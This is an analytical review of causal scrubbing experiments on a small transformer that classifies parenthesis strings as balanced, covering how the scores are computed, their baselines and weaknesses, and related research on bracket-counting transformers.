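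The score does not reflect this because it averages over random choices. When the procedure picks four strings independently from a dataset of 100,000, it almost never picks the same one four times. The harmful combinations from 3a are still permitted in 3c, but they are extremely rare, so the average loss can fall even though the worst permitted replacement is at least as bad as before.

As a remedy, Chan and colleagues propose an adversary who may ask for any terms to come from the same string, provided the hypothesis allows it. For 3c or 3d, the adversary would ask for all the terms at each position to come from one string. That is experiment 3a, so both hypotheses would go back to 77%.

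Hypothesis 3b takes all the terms at a position from one string, so its improvement does not depend on separate draws. Hypothesis 3b excludes strings with hidden failures instead of diluting their effects. Hypotheses 3b and 3c both score 84%, but only 3b corrects a mistake in the account of what the network computes.

The results of 3c and 3d therefore do little to support the claim that a0, mlp0 and mlp1 carry the horizon result. If a1 carried useful information, replacing it with a random a1 should have raised the loss, but the dilution of stray signals could have hidden the increase. A fairer comparison for 3d would also take emb + a1 from a separate string, but one that matches on the horizon test at i. Dilution would then be similar in both experiments, and comparing their losses would show whether the horizon information in those terms matters. Chan and colleagues do not report this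 comparison.

### Experiment 4: both halves together

The last experiment combines 3b with 2b, the detailed hypothesis about the counting half. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from φ(p) at position 1 and the first parenthesis, and head 2.1 gets a vector from a separate string at each position, so no head runs on a complete string any more.

The loss was 1.22, which gives a score of 72%, and the accuracy was 82%. Chan and colleagues point out that this loss is roughly the sum of the losses in the two separate experiments:

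0.53 + 0.68 = 1.21.

They take from their experiments that small imprecisions, hard to notice in a broad hypothesis, add up as the hypothesis becomes more specific.

The near-perfect sum is partly a coincidence, though. Hypotheses 2b and 3b both build on 1b, which has a loss of 0.30, so the sum counts that loss twice. Hypothesis 2b adds 0.23 to 1b's loss, and 3b adds 0.38. If the added losses simply accumulated, experiment 4 should have had a loss of about 0.91. The actual loss was about 0.3 higher, or roughly three standard errors, so the errors in the two halves seem to make each other worse.

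The way cross-entropy loss works could explain this. Suppose the model normally favors the right answer by 10 units of log-odds (the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities). An error in either half alone that removes 8 units leaves a margin of 2 and a loss of only 0.13. If both halves have such an error in the same run, the margin becomes −6 and the loss is 6.0. These numbers are invented and ignore the final layer norm, but they illustrate how an error in one half can raise the loss only slightly when the other half is intact.

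The accuracy figures fit this explanation. The scrubbed model was wrong in 9% of runs in 1b, 13% in 2b and 12% in 3b. Adding the increases in 2b and 3b to the 9% gives 16%, close to the 18% in experiment 4, so the increases in error rate roughly add. But the model became more confident in its mistakes. Dividing the loss by the error rate gives at most 4.1 nats per mistake in 2b, 5.7 in 3b and 6.8 in experiment 4.

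The combined hypothesis is still incomplete. It traces the counting information from the parentheses through head 0.0 to the final readout, but does not specify the route through the MLPs. It traces the horizon half back only to the input to layer 2, where each vector still comes from an ordinary run on a complete string. Chan and colleagues call their explanation of head 2.1's input especially vague and suggest applying the methods of experiment 2 to it. A hypothesis that also traced the horizon half back to head 0.0 would permit more replacements than experiment 4 did, and any errors in the added claims could lower the score below 72%.

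## What the scores can and cannot show

The combined hypothesis's score of 72% corresponds to a loss of 1.22, more than twice that of a model that ignores its input. The score therefore doesn't show that the hypothesis captures most of what the network does.

### A model that ignores the string

Suppose a model gives every string a 26% probability of being balanced, which is the share of balanced strings in the dataset. Its average loss is

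−(0.26 · ln 0.26 + 0.74 · ln 0.74) = 0.573.

Chan and colleagues' scale assigns 0% to shuffled labels and 100% to the intact network. On that scale, always guessing the fixed probability that gives the lowest loss scores 87%.

| Experiment | Loss ± standard error | Difference from the constant guess | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 0.52 ± 0.04 | −0.05 | 88% |
| 1b | 0.30 ± 0.03 | −0.27 | 91% |
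| 2a | 0.55 ± 0.04 | −0.02 | 87% |
| 2b | 0.53 ± 0.04 | −0.04 | 87% |
| 3a | 0.97 ± 0.06 | +0.40 | 85% |
| 3b | 0.68 ± 0.05 | +0.11 | 88% |
| 3c | 0.69 ± 0.05 | +0.12 | 87% |
| 3d | 0.81 ± 0.05 | +0.24 | 87% |
| 4 | 1.22 ± 0.07 | +0.65 | 82% |

Experiments 1a, 1b, 2a and 2b beat the constant guess, and the other five do not. Only 1b beats it clearly, by about nine standard errors. The margins in 1a, 2a and 2b are at most slightly more than one standard error, so they could be noise.

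The results look better when measured by accuracy. A model that always predicts "unbalanced" is right 74% of the time, and every scrubbed model does better. With 2,000 runs, the standard error of these accuracies is below one percentage point, which is too small to explain even the gap between 74% and the 82% in experiment 4.

Accuracy and loss give different results because loss also depends on confidence. The constant guess has a loss of 1.35 nats on each balanced string and 0.30 on each unbalanced one. The scrubbed model in experiment 4 makes fewer mistakes than a model that always answers "unbalanced", but its average loss per mistake can be nearly 7 nats.

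### Confidence and recalibration

One of the study's authors later raised this comparison in a comment and said the original write-up should probably have included it. The comment first gives the final score as 80%, but later gives the 72% and the loss of 1.22 from the table, so the 80% looks like a mistake.

The author still considers the explanation meaningful. Causal scrubbing preserves the usual variation in the activations, and the network is very confident, so a scrubbed model usually stays confident even when the swaps lead it to the wrong answer. Its outputs could still contain a lot of information about the right answer. Researchers could recover that information by fitting a linear function that converts the outputs into better-calibrated probabilities. The author expected the result to do much better than a constant guess, but did not report trying it.

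The published accuracies are enough to confirm part of this. Take only the scrubbed model's yes-or-no answer and always give that answer a probability of a, where a is the model's accuracy. The average loss is then

−a · ln a − (1 − a) · ln(1 − a).

The corrected loss is 0.47 for experiment 4, where the accuracy a is 0.82, and 0.42 for experiment 3a. Both are below 0.573, the loss from the constant guess. The formula gives a loss of 0.573 when a = 0.74, so any scrubbed model that is right more than 74% of the time beats the constant guess after this correction.

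In every experiment, the scrubbed model's answers carry information about the labels, and the losses above 0.573 come from overconfidence. However, the improvement in experiment 4 is less than a fifth of the constant guess's loss, which is too small to call "much better". A correction that also used the scrubbed model's degree of confidence might do better, but this would need to be tested.

Tao Lin, whom Redwood Research lists as a co-author of the parenthesis study, was not satisfied with the defence. He did not object in principle to evaluations in which a model does worse than a constant guess, but he thought the researchers should not expect others to care about such numbers without extensive justification, including adversarial tests.

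The recalibration argument answers only part of Lin's objection. It shows that scrubbing leaves useful information in the output, but this can happen even when the hypothesis is wrong in important ways. The control for 2a wrongly treated head 0.0's output as irrelevant to heads 1.0 and 2.0 but still recovered 84% of the loss.

### Where to put the zero

Chan and colleagues set the score's zero at the loss with shuffled labels because they wanted to explain why the network makes its particular guesses. Causal scrubbing also has no natural way to produce a constant guess. The scrubbed model combines activations from a confident network, so it usually still gives confident answers even when a hypothesis removes all the relevant information. The hypothesis that nothing in the network matters therefore has a loss of 4.30, rather than the 0.573 of a constant guess.

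The table shows what would happen if the constant guess scored 0% instead.

| Hypothesis | Zero at shuffled labels | Zero at the constant guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 88% | 9% |
| 1b | 93% | 48% |
| 2a | 88% | 4% |
| 2b | 88% | 8% |
| 3a | 77% | −69% |
| 3b | 84% | −19% |
| 3c | 84% | −20% |
| 3d | 81% | −41% |
| 4 | 72% | −113% |
| Nothing matters | 0% | −650% |

Moving the zero makes the differences between hypotheses look larger. The gap between 1b and 2a, for example, grows from about 5 points to 44. The order of the hypotheses stays the same, because moving the zero only stretches and shifts the scale.

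The constant-guess scale has its own drawback, because it depends heavily on the network's confidence. If we doubled all the network's final log-odds, its yes-or-no answers would stay the same, but the loss on each confident mistake would roughly double. The shuffled loss and most of the scrubbed losses would also roughly double, so the original percentages would change little. But the constant guess would still have a loss of 0.573, so more of the hypotheses might do worse than the constant guess, even though the explanations would be no worse.

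We cannot tell from either zero how high a good explanation should score. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are not obviously good or bad, only better or worse than other scores. Scoring many rival hypotheses with the same structure could give a more useful reference point. For example, a rival to 1b could claim that heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the horizon result and that head 2.1 carries the count result. If many such rivals scored around 90%, the 93% for 1b would be much less impressive. Chan and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

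### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a trained network in advance, so it is hard to check whether better explanations get better scores. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by building small computations by hand and testing correct and incorrect hypotheses about them.

In one test, the computation added four digits in a fixed order. The researchers wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order, and measured the squared error after scrubbing. The correct hypothesis had an error of 0, and random labels gave 68.2. Swapping the two digits that the computation adds first did not increase the error, since their sum is the same either way. Otherwise, the error grew as a hypothesis got more of the intermediate sums wrong.

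This result supports using scores to compare hypotheses, at least for a computation that makes no mistakes. The parenthesis classifier makes almost none on random strings.

A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* suggested thinking of the method as a way to work out what a hypothesis predicts. The prediction is that making all the permitted swaps together will leave the average output unchanged. On this view, a false hypothesis can pass because its prediction may still be true. The commenter also rejected the complaint that causal scrubbing is too strict, because a hypothesis whose prediction fails cannot be exactly true.

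By that standard, all nine hypotheses about the classifier are false. Even 1b has a loss of 0.30, about ten standard errors above the intact loss. The method does not clearly show how much it matters that they are false. Redwood Research admits to an inconsistency. Causal scrubbing permits swaps only between strings with exactly equal features, but the researchers accept hypotheses that preserve performance only roughly.

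The researchers had begun work on a more general version, in which a hypothesis can make some swaps more likely than others. A hypothesis about head 0.0 could then favour swaps between strings with similar proportions of open parentheses, without requiring the proportions to fall on the same side of a threshold. They had not settled several basic questions, such as how to combine two hypotheses into one.

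### Errors that cancel in the average

Scheurer and colleagues also found false hypotheses that recovered 100% of the loss. In one example, a computation adds up a list of numbers but wrongly adds 2 to the total. The last number in the list is 1 or −1, with equal probability. Under the false hypothesis, this last number does not matter, so causal scrubbing can replace it with the last number from another list.

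| Original last number | Replacement | Share of runs | Error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 4 |
| 1 or −1 | the same | 50% | 2 |

Scrubbing changed the output in half the runs, but the average error stayed at 2 because the swaps that happened to correct the computation's mistake offset those that made it worse. The hypothesis gets a perfect score because the error did not rise towards 6, the error with random labels.

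This can happen only when the original model makes errors that scrubbing can correct. The intact parenthesis classifier has a loss of 0.0003, so correcting all its errors would raise the score by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. This effect therefore can't explain any of the study's high scores.

An average score can still hide differences between groups of strings. In 3a, the loss was 3.61 on balanced strings and close to zero on unbalanced ones. We can estimate a score for each group if we assume that a shuffled output from the wrong class gives a loss of about 11.2 nats, whichever class the string belongs to. The shuffled loss on balanced strings is then about 8.3, because 74% of the replacements come from unbalanced strings. The estimated scores are about 56% on balanced strings and 99% on unbalanced ones, which average to the reported 77%.

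Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs, and report that researchers at Redwood Research had started to do so. Chan and colleagues looked at individual swaps when they discovered the information at the end marker, and reported losses by class for some experiments.

A reader of the method's appendix proposed a different safeguard, comparing the scrubbed output with the model's original output instead of the true label. This would expose the false hypothesis about the list of numbers, but it would make little difference for the classifier, which almost always gives the true label with high confidence. The developers prefer the expected loss because an explanation that has to reproduce every output must also account for noise in the model's behaviour.

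Comparing outputs would also miss effects that cancel inside the model. Redwood Research gives the example of a model with a useful rule of thumb and other components that suppress the rule when it doesn't apply. When the rule does apply, these components only hurt performance. A hypothesis that leaves them out can make the rule seem more effective than it is in the intact model, so the researchers may overlook other components that contribute to the result.

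The gains in 3c and 3d, where separate draws diluted stray failure signals, are a related case from the classifier itself.

### Features that go together in the data

Chan and colleagues note that many features in their dataset could help separate balanced strings from unbalanced ones. We can calculate how well a few simple rules would do this if, as before, the strings have length 40 and the unbalanced ones come from fair coin flips.

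| Rule for answering "balanced" | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never | 74% |
| The string starts with `(` and ends with `)` | about 82% |
| The string passes the equal-count test | about 91% |
| The string passes the horizon test | about 91% |

A rule that uses only two characters is right about as often as the scrubbed model in experiment 4. The equal-count test alone does about as well as the scrubbed model in experiment 1b.

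The two-test algorithm is still better than these rules, because it would classify every string correctly if run as a program. The scores instead measure how the network performs when researchers make the swaps that the hypothesis permits. The comparison shows that a scrubbed model can keep an accuracy of 82% or even 91% while losing much of the information that the full algorithm needs.

The score also depends on the mix of strings in the dataset. If Chan and colleagues had used many more strings that fail only the horizon test, or that have equal counts and start with `)`, the wrong feature in 1a would have permitted harmful swaps much more often. The score for 1a would then probably have been lower, even with the same network and hypothesis.

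*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* points out that two algorithms can give identical results on every string in a dataset and different results elsewhere, so a test on that dataset cannot tell them apart by their outputs. The post warns that an interpretation is only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation that fits it. A high score on random strings is therefore no evidence that the account describes the network's behaviour on the adversarial strings that Chan and colleagues left out.

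### What a single node can hide

A hypothesis can also be right about what a part of a network computes without specifying how. Suppose a researcher claims that one node sorts a list. The claim holds whether the node uses quicksort or mergesort, because both methods return the same sorted list. Scheurer and colleagues warn that readers can easily take such a claim to mean the most obvious method, although the test doesn't show which one the model uses.

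A reply to *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* points out that this limit comes from vague hypotheses and not always from the method. If the hypothesis breaks quicksort into several steps and matches each to a part of the model, causal scrubbing should give it a poor score when the model uses mergesort.

Experiment 1a treats the whole computation behind head 2.1 as one node, labelled as the horizon test. The score would be the same if the network computed that result in a completely different way, such as by scanning from the left on strings with equal counts. The more detailed experiments rule out some of these alternatives, but none tests how the MLPs turn a proportion into a pass or a fail.

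The test also depends on how researchers divide the network's graph, which they can do in different ways without changing its outputs. The split in 2b could hide errors in head 0.0's proportions, and the splits in 3c and 3d raised the scores without improving the explanation of the network. Checking that the new graph computes the same function as the network would not have revealed either problem, because all these splits are mathematically exact.

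### Looking for the worst permitted swaps

Researchers at Redwood Research think an adversary could solve many of these problems. They regard an explanation as an argument that further arguments can overturn. After one person proposes a hypothesis, an adversary may add the claims that most change the scrubbed model's behaviour. If the hypothesis has left out an important mechanism, the adversary can add it and the score will change.

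Chan and colleagues use a simple adversary for 3c and 3d, who asks for terms to come from the same string. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* also discusses a harsher adversary who, when a hypothesis treats many strings as interchangeable, always uses the most damaging one.

We can estimate what this would do to 3a. Random draws already made the scrubbed model reject more than half of the balanced strings, and an adversary could insist on a hidden failure in every run. If this made the model reject all balanced strings with its usual confidence, the loss would be at least

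0.26 · 11.2 = 2.9,

and the score would fall to about 32%, even if every unbalanced string kept its correct answer. The researchers did not run this test, so the figure is only an illustration.

If a feature is right for 98% of the permitted strings, the adversary in the harsher test will always choose from the other 2%. The result would show that the hypothesis is not exactly true, which we already know, and we would learn little about how well it describes ordinary runs. The harsher test would be more useful to someone who needs to rely on the explanation for unusual inputs. Chan and colleagues aimed to explain a low average loss on random strings, and for that aim an adversary who only adds plausible claims seems fairer.

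### Swaps that should change the answer

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the answer unchanged. The interchange interventions in the causal abstraction research of Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and their collaborators also include swaps that should change the answer.

Stanford AI Lab illustrates the idea with a network that adds three numbers. In the proposed explanation, the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. On the input 1, 3, 5, the intermediate sum is 4 and the output is 9. On 4, 5, 6, the intermediate sum is 9. If we replace the 4 in the first calculation with this 9, the explanation's output becomes 9 + 5 = 14. We then make the same swap in the network, at the place where the intermediate sum is supposed to be. If the network also outputs 14, this is evidence that it represents the intermediate sum there.

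The same approach would work for the parenthesis classifier. An experimenter could run the network on `())(` but replace head 2.1's output with its output from a run on `(())`. The string `())(` passes the start-open-and-equal-count test, and head 2.1's output would now indicate that the horizon test is passed too. The explanation therefore predicts that the network will classify `())(` as balanced, although it isn't. If head 2.0 also carries information about the horizon failure, as the attribution scores suggest, the network may still classify the string as unbalanced.

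A swap in the opposite direction would test whether head 2.1 alone can make the model reject a string. Causal scrubbing makes this swap only when the reference input fails only the horizon test. At length 40, such strings make up about 4% of the dataset, so they have little effect on the score. Researchers could use interchange interventions to test each combination of passes and failures equally often.

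The main score in this line of work, interchange intervention accuracy, measures how often the network gives the answer the explanation predicts after a swap. It does not depend on the network's confidence, so a few very confident mistakes cannot dominate it as they dominate the loss in experiment 4. Researchers would still need a baseline, because a network that always gave the same answer would score well if the explanation predicted that answer for most of the chosen swaps.

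Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) show in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* that causal scrubbing and interchange interventions each accept some hypotheses that the other rejects. Causal scrubbing can mix more strings in a single run, but it always accepts the hypothesis that every component carries the entire string, because that hypothesis permits no informative swaps. Interchange interventions can reject it because they also make swaps that change the hypothesis's intermediate values.

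### Later doubts about the numbers

In a comment under the main write-up of the method, one of the Redwood Research researchers behind the work said their "biggest regret" concerned how to interpret the scores. They had thought they knew how, but after a few months were "pretty confused". The researcher mentioned scores "like 20% and 50%" for the induction and parenthesis explanations. These match neither the 72% for the combined parenthesis hypothesis nor the published induction scores, which ranged from 35% for a simple hypothesis to 86% for a refined one.

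The researcher would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored around 95% basically correct. Of the nine hypotheses about the classifier, only 1b comes close to that score, and it treats the computation behind each head as a single unit. The researcher thought it better to call the lower-scoring explanations partially correct, which leaves open how to measure partial correctness and how much of it is enough. These explanations might be good enough for practical use in AI alignment, or too incomplete to be useful.

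Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later reviewed the work. He still thought the score was by a wide margin the most reasonable available measure of how much an explanation accounts for. He also doubted that a simpler procedure could have given a single number for a whole explanation, since this requires making all the swaps at once. In his view, the method makes explanations look bad because they are unimpressive. The results helped persuade his team to give up interpretability research a few months later, and he came to believe that fully faithful explanations are out of reach for models more complex than toy examples.

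That conclusion goes well beyond what the parenthesis experiments alone can support. They show that one account of one small network was incomplete, and they led to specific improvements, such as the adjusted proportion and the stricter requirement for the end marker. Shlegeris also drew on the team's other results, including those on language models.

Both the regretful comment and the review recommend judging work on model internals by whether it helps with some further task. The comment suggests using causal scrubbing scores to guide the search for an explanation, then checking whether the explanation helps researchers with a task such as constructing inputs that fool the model.

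The parenthesis classifier would suit such a test. The adjusted proportion implies that some horizon failures leave only a very small signal for the later layers. The hardest failures to detect should be in long strings that start with `(`, have equal counts of `(` and `)`, and dip below the horizon by a single step in the middle. Researchers could generate these strings and check whether the network misclassifies them more often than other unbalanced strings with equal counts, as the account predicts. Chan and colleagues suggest that a more exact description of head 0.0's attention could help predict adversarial examples, but they do not report trying it.

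## Evidence from other bracket-checking transformers and from theory

In the count-and-horizon account, a transformer counts brackets with averages and then checks whether the running count ever became invalid. Researchers have proved that transformers can do both, and have found similar averaging in other trained models. The evidence that trained models do the second step is more mixed. Many transformers check nesting only roughly, and some don't check it at all if comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets is enough to classify their training data.

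### A construction that counts with averages

Dyck-1 is the set of balanced strings with one kind of bracket. In *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) gave explicit weights for a transformer that recognises Dyck-1 and some more general sets.

In their construction, each `(` starts as the vector (1, −1) and each `)` as (−1, 1). All keys are zero, so a query gives the same score to every position it can read and spreads its attention evenly. A causal mask stops it from reading anything to its right. If the first i characters contain o_i open and c_i closed brackets, the attention output at position i is

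( (o_i − c_i)/i , (c_i − o_i)/i ).

A ReLU then sets negative numbers to zero. The second number is positive only where the string so far has more `)` than `(`. The string is balanced if the second number is zero at every position and the first is zero at the last position.

| String | (o_i − c_i)/i, from left to right | More `)` than `(` at any point? | Zero at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 1, 1/3, 0 | no | yes |
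| `())(` | 1, 0, −1/3, 0 | yes | yes |
| `)(()` | −1, 0, 1/3, 0 | yes | yes |
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1/3, −1/2 | yes | no |

These are the horizon test and the equal-count test, with the brackets scanned from the left. If a proportion p of the brackets in a stretch are open, the ratio equals 2p − 1, which is the coordinate in φ(p) that head 0.0 seems to write.

*Counting Like Transformers* (2024) translates formulas of a counting logic into transformers that use a similar encoding. They store a count C(i) at position i as the fraction C(i)/(i + 1) and its negative.

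Bhattamishra and colleagues leave the last step, collecting failures from all positions, to one more layer of attention. If that layer also averaged evenly, the signal could become very small. For example, in a string of length 40 whose only failure is at position 39, the ReLU gives 1/39 there, and averaging over 40 positions reduces this to 1/1,560. Head 2.1 concentrates its attention on positions that fail, which would avoid most of this second reduction.

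### What the proof implies about a trained network

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, so the account does not require anything transformers cannot compute. The longest string the construction can handle grows exponentially with the number of bits used for each number, so precision is not an obstacle in principle. But the proof does not show that training would find these weights, or that other weights could not solve the task in a different way.

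The construction also doesn't fit the parenthesis classifier exactly, because the classifier has no causal mask, so head 0.0 has to use position to favour the tokens from the query to the end of the string. Softmax weights are always positive, so some attention still falls on earlier tokens, which is why the adjusted proportion is needed.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained small transformers to see whether they would learn something like the construction. One of their languages, Shuffle-2, has two kinds of brackets that must each balance but can cross, as in `([)]`. In the smallest model that generalised well on Shuffle-2, attention was even, the vectors for opening and closing brackets had opposite signs and similar sizes, and the attention outputs correlated at about 0.99 with the ratio of depth to length for each kind of bracket.

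Head 0.0 combines roughly even attention with nearly opposite vectors, as a separate group had found in other models. This makes it more plausible that training would produce the first step of Chan and colleagues' account. The evidence is still correlational and comes from models that the researchers selected for good generalisation.

Their task also doesn't require the second step. The models received only valid strings and had to predict, after each character, which characters could come next. In Dyck-1, a `(` is always allowed, and a `)` is allowed if the current depth is above zero, so the current ratio alone is enough to make the prediction. A model doesn't need to track whether the depth went below zero earlier, because that never happens in a valid string. The 0.99 correlation therefore supports the claim about head 0.0 but is not evidence about how head 2.1 collects failures.

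High accuracy at the lengths used in training is not enough to show that a model has learned a general counting method. Three versions of the Shuffle-2 model, trained on strings of up to 50 characters, all scored 100% at those lengths. On strings of 101 to 150 characters, the version with only a causal mask scored 93.0%, the version with absolute position encodings scored 63.3%, and the version with relative position encodings scored 3.8%. The parenthesis classifier also encodes positions and trained on strings of at most 40 parentheses, so we can't infer from its accuracy on random strings how well its method would work on longer ones.

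### Why a single component can mislead

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) challenge the practice of inferring an algorithm from individual attention patterns or weight matrices. They studied transformers that predict the next bracket in strings with several types of brackets and a limited nesting depth. The correct closing bracket depends on the type of the last unmatched opening bracket, so we might expect an attention head to attend to that bracket. Earlier researchers had reported such patterns.

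Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer doesn't need such a pattern. They assumed that the first layer supplies only the kind and depth of each bracket. For the model to predict optimally at every length, the main requirement on the second attention layer is then that matched pairs cancel out. Their argument for this has four steps:

1. Take a valid beginning of a string and insert a matched pair, such as `()`, many times. The correct prediction for the next bracket stays the same.
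2. If each pair adds something other than zero to the attention output, the total from these pairs grows with every insertion.
3. Layer norm rescales the output, so the contribution from the rest of the string becomes negligible.
4. The model then loses the information about which bracket is still unmatched, and can't predict optimally. Each pair must therefore add zero.

Many attention patterns meet this requirement, including a uniform one. Someone who saw only uniform attention would learn very little about what the model computes.

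The count-and-horizon account is compatible with this argument. Adding a matched pair to a stretch moves the proportion of open parentheses closer to 0.5 but never past it, so neither test's result changes. Chan and colleagues also needed more than the attention pattern to explain head 0.0. Its even attention shows that it takes an average, and they could tell what it averages from the nearly opposite vectors for the two parentheses.

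In a second theorem, Wen and colleagues consider pruning a large random transformer, which means setting some of its weights to zero. For any one weight matrix, there are very likely two prunings that leave that matrix identical but produce models with different functions, so nobody could tell the two models apart from that matrix alone.

To see whether this variety occurs in practice, the researchers trained two-layer models with one head per layer from 40 random starting points. Each model chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time on strings like those in training. On a test string of 16 brackets, the average squared difference between two models' attention patterns was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. When the researchers fixed the first layer so that it supplied only each bracket's type and depth, the difference fell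 to 0.24.

These results are a good reason not to expect every parenthesis classifier to divide the computation among its heads in the same way. Training the same network again might put the counting in a different head or spread it over several. Chan and colleagues studied one trained network, and their experiments don't show how typical it is.

The criticism applies less to the explanation of that one network. Wen and colleagues say their findings do not contradict work that aims to understand a particular model's circuits. Causal scrubbing tests several components together and measures the effect on the final answer, so it isn't myopic in their sense. The analysis of weights and attention before the scrubbing experiments is more open to the criticism, especially its claims about MLPs, which later experiments did not test in detail.

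### Do classifiers learn nesting or only equal counts?

Other classifiers of whole strings are a closer comparison. The ARENA training course includes bracket classification in its toy-model exercises. The classifier in the arena-in-12-weeks course may be the same trained network as Chan and colleagues', so the overlapping roles of its heads 2.0 and 2.1 are only weak evidence of what separately trained classifiers do.

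In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers on a similar task. The strings again had at most 40 parentheses, and each model gave one answer per string. The models had one to three layers, with two or four heads per layer. They also differed in their random starting weights, data order and strength of weight decay, which penalises large weights during training. Unlike Chan and colleagues' network, these models used a causal mask and gave their answer at the end marker.

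The most important difference was in the training data, where half the strings were balanced and the other half had unequal numbers of `(` and `)`. The researchers left out strings such as `())(`, which have equal counts but are badly nested, so a model could classify every training string correctly with the equal-count test alone. They then tested each model on 1,000 of the strings they had left out.

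| Behaviour on the left-out strings | Models | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all of them | 66 | 61 with one layer, 5 with three |
| Accepts those that start with `(` | 18 | all with one layer |
| Rejects at least 90% | 28 | 15 with two layers, 13 with three |
| Anything else | 158 | one, two or three |

Every model classified at least 99% of the ordinary validation strings correctly, but only three of the 270 rejected all the left-out strings. These three are among the 28 in the table. Even with enough layers, most models either behaved partway between the two rules or applied nesting imperfectly.

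These results show that we can't infer from good accuracy alone that a model checks nesting. But they don't suggest that Chan and colleagues' network relied on equal counts, because its training data contained badly nested strings with equal counts. The equal-count test alone would be right only about 91% of the time on their strings of length 40, while the network's accuracy is 99.99%, so the network must somehow detect most failures of nesting.

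The effect of depth is also consistent with Chan and colleagues' account, in which head 0.0 and the MLPs must compute which positions fail before a later head can collect the results. No one-layer model learned nesting, and the attention heads that tracked nesting failures never appeared in a first layer. Two layers of attention are enough for this computation in principle, and Bhattamishra and colleagues' construction also needs a second layer.

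### The first-character check in other models

The 18 one-layer models that depended on the first character followed the start-open-and-equal-count test almost exactly. On ordinary strings, they accepted those with equal counts and rejected the others. On the left-out strings, which all have equal counts, they accepted those that started with `(`.

Chan and colleagues had proposed this test for one part of their network, and Li and colleagues found that 18 separately trained models used it as their overall rule. This makes it less surprising that a trained network would check the first character, even though the full algorithm doesn't require that check.

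Li and colleagues also suggest why the check might arise. On their data, a model that looked only at the first character would accept every balanced string and reject half of the unbalanced ones, which makes this a useful shortcut early in training. They suspect that some models keep the shortcut after learning to count but suppress its effect on ordinary strings and not on unfamiliar ones. Many one-layer models that ended up with the equal-count rule seem to have used the shortcut at some point in training.

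Weight decay appears to remove the leftover first-character check. Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 kept the check, while all 60 trained with weight decay learned the equal-count rule.

The check in Chan and colleagues' network could have a similar origin. Alternatively, it could have remained useful throughout training, because their training data contained equal-count strings that start with `)`. Saved copies of the network from different stages of training could help distinguish these explanations. If the check appeared before the network could count, it probably began as a shortcut.

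### Heads that track failures of nesting

Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that separate positions where the running count has gone below zero from positions where it has not, on at least 80% of the relevant strings. In two- and three-layer models, finding such a head on ordinary strings was a good sign that the model would reject the left-out strings. Of the models with at least one such head, 96% rejected more than half of the left-out strings. However, 32% of the models that rejected more than half had no such head.

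The heads came in two main types. Violation-detecting heads attend more to failing positions, as Chan and colleagues report for head 2.1. Sign-matching heads attend to failing positions if the last position fails, and to non-failing positions otherwise. Among the models with heads that tracked failures, 81% had only sign-matching heads, 9% had only violation-detecting heads, and 8% had both.

To test what these heads do, the researchers made every head in a model spread its attention evenly. Models with violation-detecting heads then usually accepted more of the badly nested strings, as expected if these heads help detect failures. Models with sign-matching heads usually accepted fewer. Their attention patterns had correctly predicted that the models would tend to reject such strings, even though the patterns were making the models worse at rejecting them. Changing one head at a time gave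 similar but weaker results.

The behaviour of the violation-detecting heads supports the proposed role of head 2.1. The sign-matching heads show why an attention pattern alone would not have been enough evidence for that role. Chan and colleagues also swapped head 2.1's output between strings that agree on the horizon test, which directly tests whether other differences between those strings affect the answer.

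Making all attention uniform reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average. Li and colleagues conclude that a component can seem unimportant on familiar data and still matter on unusual inputs. In their experiment, the equal-count test is enough to classify every ordinary string correctly, so a model could lose its ability to check nesting without making more mistakes on those strings.

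Nesting does matter for some of Chan and colleagues' random strings, so their experiments test it to some extent. But about half of the badly nested strings with equal counts start with `)`, so the first-character check can reject them without head 2.1. The rest make up only about 4% of the dataset at length 40, so a flaw in head 2.1 that affected only some of them could be hard to see in the average loss.

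### A bracket-counting circuit in a model of Python code

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes another network that counts by averaging. The researchers trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, hoping to leave fewer connections to trace. In one task, a model had to close a flat list with `]` and a nested list with `]]`.

The circuit has three steps. First, the starting vector of each `[` activates a detector for opening brackets. Second, an attention head averages this signal evenly over all tokens so far and writes the result as a measure of list depth. Third, another head responds only if this measure is large enough, and its response makes the model predict `]]`.

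The first two steps resemble head 0.0's proposed computation. The third step also turns a graded quantity into a yes-or-no result, although an attention head does this instead of an MLP. The task is simpler than checking a whole string, because the model only has to choose between two endings, not decide whether an earlier bracket was misplaced.

To validate their circuits, the researchers froze all other nodes at their average activations and found that the circuits could still do the tasks. Removing the circuits' own nodes severely harmed performance. The researchers also changed individual activations to check their descriptions of what the nodes do. For the bracket circuit, they had to remove some redundant parts by hand and rescale others to compensate. They say they are "reasonably confident" in the resulting account, but think that full confidence in their circuits would require some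 variant of causal scrubbing.

Their most informative check was to predict new mistakes. The circuit averages over all the preceding text, so an unmatched `[` in a code comment should make a flat list look nested. Adding such comments got the model to close a flat list with `]]`. The researchers also predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the average, and the model wrongly closed such lists with a single `]`. The same attack worked on ordinary dense models of similar ability.

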